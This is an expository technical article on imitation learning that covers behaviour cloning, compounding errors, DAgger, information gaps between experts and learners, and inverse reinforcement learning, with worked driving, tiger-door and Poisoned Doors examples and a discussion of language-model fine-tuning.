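# Imitation learning: what counts as an expert, and what happens when the expert knows more than the learner

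## Imitation learning and the information behind an action

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the learner, is trained to do a task by copying an expert that can already do it. The expert provides demonstrations, which are records of what it did in particular situations. A training procedure then adjusts the learner until its actions resemble the recorded ones. The expert is often a person but can also be a computer program. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more proficient agents, human or otherwise, that provide data about their behaviour.

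The main attraction of imitation learning is that many tasks are easier to show than to program. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of driving and knot-tying, which a person can demonstrate but would struggle to score with a formula. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs such a score because the system learns by trying actions and receiving a reward for each. Some imitation methods use demonstrations to infer what reward the expert was pursuing. The most direct method, behaviour cloning, copies the expert's actions without inferring the reasons for them.

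### Copying a driver

Driving is the standard example. In the late 1980s, the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to steer a vehicle from camera images. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, repeated the idea at NVIDIA with a far larger network. They mounted three cameras behind a car's windshield and recorded video while a person drove, reading the steering angle from the car's internal data network. Each training example paired one video frame with one steering command. They collected about 72 hours of driving, and the trained system steered by itself for roughly 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey. Importantly, that figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another.

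Let O be what the learner observes at a given moment (the camera frame) and A the action (the steering command). A policy gives the probability of each action given what the actor has observed, so the learner's policy is π(A | O). Behaviour cloning fits this policy by supervised learning, meaning it learns to predict a label (the expert's action) from an input (the learner's observation).

The usual measure of error is the log-loss. For n recorded pairs it is

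L = −(1/n) · [log π(A₁ | O₁) + log π(A₂ | O₂) + … + log π(Aₙ | Oₙ)]

and training changes the learner's parameters to make L as small as possible. Suppose the driver steered left in some frame. If the learner had given "left" a probability of 0.8, that frame adds about 0.22 to the sum. If the learner had given it 0.1, the frame adds about 2.30, and the figure grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss depends only on the probability of what the expert actually did. Whether the action was wise doesn't enter into it.

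The best a learner can do, therefore, is match the expert's frequencies. If drivers went left in 70 out of 100 frames that look identical to the learner, the log-loss is lowest when the learner gives "left" a probability of 0.7. Bojarski and colleagues used squared error, the squared difference between predicted and recorded steering, which suits a continuous quantity. Minimising it is the same as minimising the log-loss of a learner whose probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its predicted angle.

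### How small errors compound

This resembles labelling photographs, except that a wrong turn of the wheel changes what the camera records next, whereas a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so footage of them contains few examples of getting back from the edge. Bojarski and colleagues found data from human driving alone insufficient for this reason, writing that without examples of recovery the car would "slowly drift off the road".

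Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. If the learner errs with probability ε in the kinds of situations the expert met, then over T steps the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. This is because a mistake can happen at any step, and each one can leave the learner in situations the expert never met for all the steps that remain. Take a car that makes ten steering decisions a second and errs once in a thousand. Over ten seconds, isolated errors would come to 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound allows 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that a learner does this badly on some problems.

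Off-policy imitation learns only from situations the expert reached, and plain behaviour cloning is the main example. On-policy imitation uses situations the learner reached. The best-known version is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The learner drives, the expert gives the correct action for each situation that came up, and the learner is retrained on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the learner's own errors lead to. The expected cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert could quickly recover from any single mistake. DAgger requires the expert to stay available throughout training.

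Some partial remedies take less work. Bojarski and colleagues took images from the two side cameras, treated them as views from a car that had strayed, and labelled them with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) disturbed the steering while a person drove, then trained on the person's corrections and left the disturbance out of the data.

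How much errors compound depends on whether actions are continuous or discrete. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for continuous actions, such as a robot's joint movements, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner's policy is smooth and has no randomness, this can happen even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. They also found that plain behaviour cloning avoids this exponential growth when the expert's data are spread widely enough, which fits the experience with disturbed steering. For discrete actions, such as choosing a word or a chess move, the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, and training with log-loss can remove that growth in some settings.

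Behaviour cloning may also fail because the learner cannot represent the expert's policy however much data it has, as when it lacks the expert's information. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that behaviour cloning got much worse in simulated walking tasks as the tasks got longer, and suggests that this kind of mismatch is a more fundamental cause than limited data.

### What the expert had and the learner lacks

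Everything above assumes that the expert and the learner observe the same things. Textbooks seldom state this, but Codevilla and colleagues describe it as an "implicit assumption" that the observations fully explain the expert's actions. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that methods that infer a reward rely on it as much as behaviour cloning does.

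When the assumption fails, the expert's action depends on both O and hidden information U, which the learner cannot observe. The expert's policy is then πᴱ(A | O, U), while the learner's policy can only be π(A | O). The difference between the information the expert used and the information the learner has when it must act is the information gap, and the resulting loss in performance is the imitation gap. Under log-loss, the learner's policy tends towards an average of the expert's policies over the possible values of U. If the learner later treats one of its own guesses as an informed expert's choice, it makes an error known as self-delusion.

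An information gap is a separate problem from compounding errors, and more data or more correction does not necessarily fix it. An expert who labels the situations the learner encounters still sees U when choosing the labels. *RAIL* (2026) tested the effect of the gap fairly cleanly. Four imitation methods, including behaviour cloning and DAgger, had failed in simulated environments where the teacher observed more than the student. *RAIL* reran all four with the same training protocols but gave the student the same information as the teacher. All four then matched or came close to the teacher in every environment.

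Information gaps come in four kinds, and the remedies differ.

The expert may have information that the learner lacks. Zhang and colleagues imagine learning to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage gives the speed and position of each car, but a driver also reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the footage does not show. In a toy version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver scores a perfect 1 every time, while a learner that copies the driver's visible behaviour exactly scores 0.5 on average, no better than tossing a coin. Osa and colleagues describe a person walking around an obstacle that a robot's sensors do not detect. The robot learns to make the same detour when nothing is there. An expert program can also have information about the future. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) describes an expert for scheduling patients that knows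 who will arrive later. It turned away almost none of the high-priority patients. A learned scheduler has to decide without knowing the arrivals, so its performance suffers however well it learns.

The expert may also remember or know things that the learner doesn't. A commuter slows before a puddle because he saw a pothole there yesterday. The camera records the puddle, but nothing in the frame explains the braking. Giving the learner a memory of earlier frames would help with things that happened a minute ago on the same trip, but not with what the commuter learned last week or with knowing that children come out of a certain school at three o'clock.

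The expert may also have more time or capacity to compute than the learner. A chess master thinks for half an hour before moving a pawn, and a pupil looking at the same board has to answer in five seconds. The pupil can see everything that determines the move but can't redo the calculation, so its result plays the part of U. Engineers often create this gap on purpose. Ross and colleagues trained a learner to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planner. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), the expert is a search procedure that keeps improving the order of a list of jobs, and a language model learns to write out a good order one job at a time. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count speed among the chief benefits of imitation, because algorithmic experts are often slow and trained networks are fast. This is the only gap that a larger learner, or one with more time to think, can close without new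 facts about the world.

Finally, the expert may be pursuing a goal that nobody stated. Suppose two drivers reach the same junction with identical camera footage up to that point, and one turns left for home while the other turns right for the shops. Codevilla and colleagues quote Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, as reporting that at a fork the network could output two very different directions at once and swing between them. Even a learner that settled on one direction would, in their words, "wander the streets". They therefore gave the network a command such as "turn right at the next intersection", both in training and in use, which moves part of the goal from U into O. Bojarski and colleagues had avoided this problem by training only on frames in which the driver kept to a lane, which is why their 98% excludes turns.

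Real demonstrations usually mix these. A taxi driver sees better than the dashboard camera, knows the city from twenty years of driving, and knows where the passenger wants to go.

### The same account for text

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Supervised fine-tuning trains such a model further on example answers. It is behaviour cloning in which O is the request together with the answer so far, A is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the answer. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the training objective as the log-loss on expert demonstrations, which is the formula given above for steering. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that training raises the probability of each next token the expert wrote, and that after a few thousand examples the model's output begins to resemble the expert's in format and phrasing.

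Fine-tuning is also off-policy because, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains, the training text comes from outside rather than from the current model. The model is trained to continue the expert's words but in use continues its own, so one odd sentence may put it in a context that training never covered. Researchers who work on text call this exposure bias. For agents that carry out long tasks on websites, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) invokes the same quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell derived. The on-policy remedy also applies to language models. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes a form of distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the target for each token.

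A language model's training examples can also leave out information the expert used. For example, an office assistant gets an email asking when the budget meeting is, checks the calendar, and replies that it has moved to Thursday. If that exchange becomes a training example, O is the email and the first words of the reply, A is "Thursday", and U is the calendar. Training on it makes the model more likely to name a day at that point in a reply, but the example doesn't show that the assistant checked the calendar.

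## What makes a source an expert

In imitation learning, an expert need not be trying to teach. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) uses "mentor" for any agent that a learner can learn from, including one that is unwilling or unaware. Behaviour cloning still places four conditions on a source. The source must act, meaning that it chooses among alternatives in response to its situation. There must be a record of its actions or of the traces they left. The learner must be able to perform comparable actions. The behaviour must also be worth reproducing for the learner's purpose.

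A novel's author counts as an expert because the author chose every word. Nobody chose the values in a year of temperature readings, so a system can learn to forecast them but has no one to imitate.

Price and Boutilier divide the need for comparable actions into two parts. The mentor's situations must correspond to situations the learner can be in, and the learner must be able to make the same changes. A robot on wheels can follow a person's example along a corridor but not up stairs.

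Whether behaviour is worth reproducing depends on more than skill. Osa and colleagues point out that recordings include unnecessary motions, which someone has to remove. Plain imitation also copies the expert's mistakes, so the learner normally can't outperform the expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most of the literature assumes near-optimal experts, although real experts are often fallible.

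Still, an expert can be slightly worse than optimal without harming the learner. The patient scheduler mentioned earlier, from Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau's *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), learns by copying an optimisation program. Letting the program stop once its answer was within 2% of the best possible roughly halved the computation, and the results were comparable to those from near-optimal demonstrations.

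### Optimal given what?

One expert may act optimally given full information about the world, and another optimally given only what it can observe. The two can behave in opposite ways, as a standard puzzle about a tiger shows. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) uses a simplified version in which a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and opening the other door earns 100 points. Listening loses 1 point and reveals for certain where the tiger is.

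An expert that can see through the doors opens the safe one and scores 100. It never listens, because listening would lose it a point for no benefit. An expert that can't see through them listens, then opens the safe door, and scores 99. A learner that also can't see through the doors scores 99 if it copies the second expert. If it copies the first, it has no example of listening to copy, so it opens a door at random and averages 50.

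An agent may also need to listen more than once. Suppose hearing is right only 85% of the time, opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door earns about 6.7 points on average. An expert with ordinary hearing therefore demonstrates how long to listen, which an expert that sees the tiger never has to work out.

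Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action yields information worth more than its cost, but an expert with full information would never take it, then copying that expert loses at least the difference. In their example, a drone searches nine grid squares for a car. It can climb to see all nine at once, but an expert that already has the car's location flies straight there and never demonstrates the climb. *To Distill or Decide?* describes the failure to encourage information-gathering as a well-documented problem with learning from informed experts.

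Meher, He and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *Racing the Clock*, using a simulated robot that searches buildings for objects such as chairs. They built two experts on the same planning method. One had the location of every target from the start, so it only had to choose a route. The other had the layout of the rooms it had observed, glimpses through doorways, and statistics from other buildings about which rooms tend to hold which objects. It did not have the contents of rooms it hadn't entered.

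The expert given the target locations collected more objects than the less informed room-by-room expert, but it trained a worse student. With a budget of 2,000 actions, its student found 65.5% of the reachable targets, while the room-by-room expert's student found 72.7%. Even an expert that simply headed for unexplored space trained a better student, which found 68.5%. The test covered only ten buildings, but the room-by-room expert's student came first at every budget.

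Gawas and colleagues saw a similar pattern in assigning patients. Learners did best when they copied an expert that planned for several possible futures. They did worse when the expert was given the actual future or planned for a single assumed one. Correcting the learner with DAgger helped mainly when the expert had been given the actual future, and so had provided poor examples to begin with.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) proposes that an expert's extra information is safe if the learner can reconstruct it from what it perceives in use. For example, an expert that reads a car's exact speed from a simulator does little harm if the learner can estimate speed from successive camera frames. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) treats the choice of expert as a trade-off, because a better-informed expert performs better but may be harder for the learner to match. Its compromise is an expert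 that matches the informed expert's choices as closely as it can while staying within a set distance of what an uninformed expert would do.

### Who can serve as an expert

In practice, most experts fall into a few groups, which differ in what information the experts act on and how much of it is recorded.

| Who acts | Information available when acting | What the record contains | What is missing |
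|---|---|---|---|
| A human demonstrator, such as a driver | Senses, memory, practised skill, a purpose | Sensor readings and control commands | Whatever the sensors missed, and the purpose |
| A user of a product | Own needs and circumstances, other documents, earlier conversations | Clicks, messages, edits | The need behind the request, and anything consulted elsewhere |
| An author of text | Experience, sources, the intended reader | Usually only the finished text | Research, discarded drafts, the events described |
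| A search program or solver | Often a full map, future events or a long computing time | The chosen action at each step | The search, and any data withheld from the learner |
| Another trained model | Its input and training, sometimes with extra material such as the answer | Its output, or a probability for every possible output | Its internal computation, and any extra material |

A designer can freely decide what information the expert gets only when the expert is a program or model. A human driver can't stop noticing brake lights unless something blocks their view. For convenience, designers often give programs more information than the learner will have. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) mentions navigation experts that compute the shortest path from a full map.

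A teacher model can also provide more detail than an ordinary demonstration. At a crossroads, a demonstration records only "turn right", while a model can give probabilities of 80% for right and 20% for left. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat distillation as a separate field because of this extra detail. The probabilities show the learner how confident the teacher is in each action, but not the reasons for that confidence.

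### Video with no recorded actions

A cooking video shows a person acting but doesn't record their muscle commands. Video of someone playing a computer game likewise shows the results of keypresses but not the keypresses. Behaviour cloning can't use either directly because neither includes the actions it would learn to predict.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, inferred the actions missing from online videos of Minecraft. They paid contractors to play while software logged each keypress and mouse movement. With 1,962 hours of this play they trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers from a stretch of video what the player did at each moment. It identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly on contractor play held back from training. They then ran it on about 70,000 hours of online video and used its predictions as labels for ordinary behaviour cloning.

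This works with relatively little labelled data because the inverse dynamics model can look at later frames. If a block breaks a moment later, the player was probably hitting it. A policy has to choose the action before seeing those frames, so it has to predict what the player wants. Baker and colleagues found that inferring actions took about a hundredth as much data as behaviour cloning.

The resulting policy could chop down trees and build crafting tables, though it built only 0.19 tables an hour, while the contractors built 5.44. Further training with reinforcement learning let it make diamond tools, which takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes.

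Later methods delay the need for labels. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) describes LAPO, which trains one network to compress the change between two successive states into a short code, and a second to predict the later state from the earlier one and the code. The code comes to stand for the unseen action. A policy then learns to predict the code from the earlier state alone, and a small labelled dataset connects codes to real commands. *ELA* (2026) trains the code, the policy and the translation into commands together.

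Some labelled actions are still necessary because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains, several actions may produce similar outcomes. For example, a player pushing forward against a wall looks much like a player doing nothing. Even perfect labels restore only the actions (A), not what the player knew (U). If a friend told the player where the diamonds were, the video shows the player walking confidently to a spot, but nothing on the screen explains why.

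### An annotator writing as the assistant

Companies that build chat assistants pay people to write example answers. An annotator is clearly taking actions, the record includes every word, and the learner can produce the same words. But the annotator is writing what the model should say, and the model has different information from the annotator.

Suppose a request asks for a summary of an attached report. The annotator can open the attachment, but the training example will contain only the request. The annotator's best reply is a good summary, but an assistant that can't open the file should ask for the text. Like listening for the tiger, asking gets information the assistant lacks. An annotator can still be a suitable expert by writing what the assistant should write with the information it has, though people find it hard to set aside what they know.

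Supervised fine-tuning on such answers can teach a model tone, layout, when to ask a question, and how to use facts it already has. If the annotator looked something up, the record could include the search and its result. A learner with the same search tool can then copy the search, rather than just an answer whose source it can't see.

Payment and instructions can change behaviour. If an employer wants short answers, the annotator also aims for brevity, whether or not the request mentions it. The Minecraft contractors are a loose parallel. As the policy trained on online video, its prediction error on that video kept falling, but its error on contractor play began to rise after seven passes through the data. Baker and colleagues suggest contractors may play differently from people who post videos, although a difference in the images could also explain the rise.

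### A mentor with different goals

Copying a mentor who has a different goal won't achieve the learner's own goal, but watching the mentor can still show the learner which moves are possible. Price and Boutilier use this in a method they call implicit imitation. Their learner does reinforcement learning with its own goal while watching how the mentor moves from one state to the next. It has no access to the mentor's actions or goals.

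The learner estimates the long-run value V(s) of being in state s as

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max{ maxₐ Σₜ P(t | s, a) V(t), Σₜ Pₘ(t | s) V(t) }

R(s) is the learner's own reward in that state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P(t | s, a) is the learner's estimate of the chance that action a leads to state t, and Pₘ(t | s) is its estimate of how often the mentor goes from s to t. The larger brackets compare the action the learner estimates to be best with doing whatever the mentor did. Every reward in the formula is the learner's own, so the learner will follow the mentor only where doing so serves the learner.

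Early in training, the learner has tried most actions only a few times, and watching the mentor's movements gives it information it lacks. A learner with perfect knowledge of its own actions would gain nothing from watching. In a maze with a 133-step solution, a learner with a mentor reached the goal reliably after about 20,000 steps, while one without a mentor took about 200,000.

In a different maze, the mentor and the learner had different destinations. The maze had a shortcut lined with squares that sent the learner back to the start, so learners tended to settle for a longer, safer route. The mentor used the shortcut on the way to its own destination. After watching the mentor, the learner learned that the shortcut also led towards the learner's goal, and reached that goal almost twice as often.

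The method fails if the mentor can do things that the learner can't. The formula gives a high value to a state because of a move the learner can never make, and the learner may keep returning to that state. Price and Boutilier dealt with this by testing whether any of the learner's own actions matched the mentor's movement, and ignoring the mentor where none did. Their method also requires the learner to see the mentor's full state, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden information.

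### A demonstrator who is mistaken

Someone walks towards a noodle shop, finds it closed and eats at a vegetarian café instead. Behaviour cloning would learn to copy the detour, but it would be more useful to learn that this person probably wanted noodles.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate such a goal. It starts with an assumption about how goals produce choices, finds a reward that makes the recorded choices likely, and then trains the learner to pursue that reward. Researchers usually assume that the expert acts nearly optimally, with random mistakes. In one common form of this assumption, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(α · EU(a)), where EU(a) is the action's expected benefit. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as α grows the choices approach optimal ones.

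A false belief isn't a random slip, because it pushes choices in a consistent direction. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, therefore inferred beliefs and preferences together:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

Here θ includes what the person values, what they believe, how much weight they give the future and how often they make mistakes. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route makes most sense as that of someone who likes noodles, but if they didn't think it was open, the route is no evidence about whether they like noodles. A learner that accepts the first explanation can suggest noodles on a day when the shop is open.

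Evans and colleagues also included temptation in their model. Some people prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Such a person may set out for the café and give in when passing a doughnut shop. In one test, the person chose doughnuts twice and once took a longer route to the café that avoided the nearby doughnut shop. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a model that didn't include temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

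This is fairly weak support, because 54% of the 50 people who judged the same three trips favoured the café, which is too close to half to show much. Their opinions were also the standard of comparison, since the person in the example was invented and had no real preferences. The same behaviour often has several explanations, too. A long walk past a closed noodle shop could reflect a false belief, an effort to avoid doughnuts or randomness, and the route alone may not show which.

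The noodle example works because the learner knows a fact that the demonstrator didn't. When the demonstrator knows something the learner doesn't, the learner may misread the behavior. For example, if a driver brakes for a tail light that the learner can't see, the learner may conclude that the driver enjoys driving slowly.

A decision-maker's uncertainty can make their preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves this for one-off yes-or-no decisions in which a person trades one kind of mistake against another. If a doctor treats a patient with a 30% chance of a disease but not one with a 10% chance, those choices show roughly how much worse the doctor considers a missed case than an unnecessary treatment. If every test were conclusive, the doctor would treat exactly the patients who were ill, and an observer would learn nothing about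 how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

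## How an imitator averages over what it cannot see

When the expert acts on information hidden from the learner, behaviour cloning fits the expert's action frequencies averaged over everything the expert might have seen, and this average becomes the learner's policy.

### The averaged policy

Take the driver who brakes for a tail light that the camera misses. Suppose the light is on in 30% of the frames that look identical to the learner, and the driver brakes with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. The learner can't tell these frames apart, so it finds braking in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of them. In general,

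P(A | O) = Σᵤ P(A | O, u) · P(u | O)

P(A | O, u) is the expert's policy when the hidden information has the value u, and P(u | O) is the probability of that value given what the learner observes. Summing their product over all values of u gives the averaged policy.

To see why log-loss leads there, hold the observation fixed. A learner with policy π has an expected log-loss of

−Σₐ P(a | O) log π(a | O) = H(A | O) + D

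H(A | O) is the entropy of the expert's actions given the observation, or how unpredictable they are to someone who sees only O. It doesn't depend on the learner's policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ P(a | O) log [P(a | O) / π(a | O)], which measures how far the learner's policy is from the averaged policy. By Gibbs' inequality, D is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the averaged policy has the lowest possible loss. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* gives essentially this proof for any learner flexible enough to represent the averaged policy.

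The imitator averages the probabilities of actions, not the actions. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the averaged policy goes left half the time and right half the time, never down the middle. But a learner trained with squared error predicts the mean steering angle, which points at the obstacle.

The weights P(u | O) also come from the training data. In a new city where the tail light is on in 60% of such frames, the driver would brake in 58% of them, but the learner would still brake in 34%.

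### The loss that training can't remove

In the driving example, a learner that has reached the averaged policy still has a log-loss of H(A | O) = 0.641. If it could also see the tail light, its loss could fall to H(A | O, U) = 0.325, which comes entirely from the driver's own inconsistency. The difference is the extra loss from not seeing the light:

I(A; U | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, U) = 0.641 − 0.325 = 0.316

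This quantity is the conditional mutual information between the action and the hidden information U, given the observation O. It measures how much, on average, learning U improves a prediction of the action made from O.

The learner's total loss is then H(A | O, U) + I(A; U | O) + D, and training changes only D. A million frames give a more precise estimate of the 34% figure than a thousand do, and a larger network may fit it better, but the learner still cannot see whether the light was on. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the part of the loss due to missing information the "observation residual" and D the fitting error.

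Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, derive the same result for language models and add that the averaged policy is at least as random as the expert's policies are on average. In the driving example, the averaged policy's entropy is about twice the driver's.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) observed what looks like this floor in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. They trained language models to match a teacher's probabilities and tracked the divergence between teacher and student. When both had only the question, the divergence fell steadily. When the teacher also had reference material, such as a worked solution, the divergence dropped for a few steps and then stayed near its starting level. The comparison is imperfect because the teacher without extra material was a separate model, while the teacher with it was a copy of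 the student.

The matched experiment in *RAIL* is better evidence. In one task, an agent starts at the centre of a grid and has to reach a target in one of the four corners, but only the teacher can see which corner. Behaviour cloning reached the target 24% of the time, about as often as picking a corner at random would, and DAgger reached it 38% of the time. When the student could also see the target, both methods succeeded every time. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time even without seeing the target, so the student's observations were enough to solve the task but not to copy this teacher.

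### Poisoned Doors

The loss formula contains no rewards, so it doesn't measure how badly the averaged policy performs. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* illustrates this with an example called Poisoned Doors, in which an agent faces N doors. The first has a combination lock and gives a reward of 1 if the agent enters the right code, which never changes. The others open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a reward of -2.

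An expert that knows the good door opens it immediately and always earns 2. To a learner without that knowledge, the expert seems to choose evenly among the N − 1 unlocked doors, so the learner does the same. Its expected reward is

[2 − 2(N − 2)] / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3) / (N − 1)

With four doors, the learner earns −0.67 on average, which is 2.67 less than the expert. Only 1.67 of that gap is avoidable, because the best policy for an agent that doesn't know the good door is to enter the code and earn 1 every time. Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, call an expert like this one "impossibly good" because it earns more than any policy without its information could.

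Raising the penalty from 2 to 2,000 would not change the demonstrations, because the expert never opens a bad door. The learner would have the same log-loss and policy, but would lose about 1,333 on average.

In a test with four doors and a code of ten symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, imitation methods scored −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the score for choosing the locked door and entering a wrong code. With 59,049 possible codes, the agent had little chance of finding the right one. Methods that combine imitation with reinforcement learning in the usual ways scored −0.17, while ADVISOR, the paper's method of switching between the two, scored 1.

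### Why information-gathering never appears

If the expert never takes action a, then P(a | O, u) = 0 for every value of the hidden information u, so the averaged policy also gives that action zero probability. This is why the learner in Poisoned Doors never tries the lock, and why a learner copying an expert that sees through doors never learns to listen for the tiger. More demonstrations from the same expert don't help, because they lack the same action. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) therefore supplements the demonstrations with prior assumptions about how heavily exploration is penalized.

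*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* includes a test where the action missing from the demonstrations is pressing a light switch. The agent must navigate around walls in the dark, and one press lights the whole grid. The expert has a complete map and walks straight to the goal without touching the switch, so its demonstrations pair black images with perfect moves. Imitation scored 0.96 out of 1 on the lit version and 0.11 on the dark one. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0.05 on the dark version, so the task was hard for other reasons too.

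Averaging can also produce behaviour that no sensible agent would choose. Suppose an agent starts at the middle of a line running from −10 to 10, with a goal at one end, and can see only one cell to each side. Its best plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. An expert that knows where the goal is always recommends walking straight towards it. If the learner trains on those recommendations at every position it might reach, it averages them and goes left or right with equal probability. It then moves back and forth at random until it sees an end, and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

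A two-dimensional version of this task confirmed that the size of the information gap matters. Learners did nearly as well as possible when their expert could see as far as they could, and much worse when the expert could see even slightly further. But the largest differences in range didn't always produce the worst learners.

### Acting on a guess as if it were an observation

Sampling from the averaged policy gives each action the same probability as drawing a value of the hidden fact u from P(u | O) and then acting as the expert would after observing that value. The learner therefore behaves like an agent that guesses u and then treats its guess as known, though nothing inside it has to resemble a guess.

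The office assistant checked the calendar before replying that the budget meeting had moved to Thursday. If the day in similar exchanges is Tuesday half the time, Thursday 30% of the time and Friday 20%, a learner without the calendar will name those days in those proportions. It will also name them without hedging, because it imitates assistants who had just read the calendar and had no reason to write "I think". This kind of imitation is one proposed explanation for false answers after fine-tuning.

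This learner is perfectly calibrated in one respect, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. It gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.3, and an assistant with the calendar writes "Thursday" 30% of the time. But the reader gets an unhedged statement that is wrong more often than not. The averaged policy predicts well what an informed expert would write, so it is a poor guide for an assistant without the calendar.

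The same mismatch affects how often a learner asks for help. If annotators know a subject well, their example answers contain few clarifying questions about it. A learner that knows less needs to ask more often, but behaviour cloning trains it to ask at the annotators' rate.

### When the learner knows more

The learner can also observe things the expert cannot. Osa and colleagues note that a robot may record sensor data faster and more accurately than a person can. If someone teaches a robot to grasp by guiding its arm, the demonstration may be suboptimal for the robot because the person doesn't see what the robot observes.

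Let W be information that the learner has and the expert lacks. W improves predictions of the expert's action only if it carries information about something the expert used. If it doesn't, then P(A | O, W) = P(A | O), and the policy with the lowest loss does not depend on W. A learner that is given a customer's address will still ask for it if the human agents it copies always had to ask. It will then make the decision those agents would have made, even if W would support a better one.

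This is usually less dangerous than acting on an imaginary fact, but it wastes effort and can make a system look less knowledgeable than it is. One learner can have both problems, asking needless questions about subjects it knows better than its experts do and too few about subjects they know better.

Giving the expert less information can be useful. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people steer a robot arm to fit pegs into matching holes while watching through its cameras. For some demonstrations, software masked the shape of the hole in the operator's view but kept the original image for the learner. The operators then had to search for the right position, and their demonstrations took longer.

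Learners trained on square and star-shaped pegs then tried two new shapes, a plus and an ellipse. Those that had copied fully sighted operators succeeded 20% of the time with the plus and 17% with the ellipse, while those that had copied blindfolded operators succeeded 100% and 96% of the time, over 24 attempts per shape. The blindfolded operators had demonstrated how to search for a fit, which also works for new shapes.

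Zisselman and colleagues used a maze game to test whether longer demonstrations alone explained the benefit. Players who saw only their immediate surroundings took 52 steps on average, against 29 for those who saw the whole maze. The learner that imitated the players with the full view was given over twice as many demonstrations, so that the total number of steps matched, but it still did poorly on new mazes.

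They also proved an upper bound on the learner's loss across tasks. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the particular task that the expert uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving I therefore reduces this term as much as doubling m. But another term counts the expert's own mistakes, so blindfolding the expert too much can hurt the learner. When heavy random noise in the images cut the operators' success rate to 58%, the learner succeeded only 21% of the time with the plus and 54% with the ellipse.

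### When the gap is one of computation

Suppose the expert and the learner both see the problem 37 × 48, and either can use a calculator for a small fee. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic writes 1,776 without using it. A learner that is bad at mental arithmetic also learns to answer without the calculator, but writes a number that only looks plausible. If the learner is better at arithmetic than the expert, it copies the expert's use of the calculator even though it doesn't need one.

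The two numbers determine their product, so O already determines U. The mutual information here is therefore zero, and an ideal learner would have nothing to average over. A learner with limited computing power still spreads its probability over several products, as if the answer were hidden.

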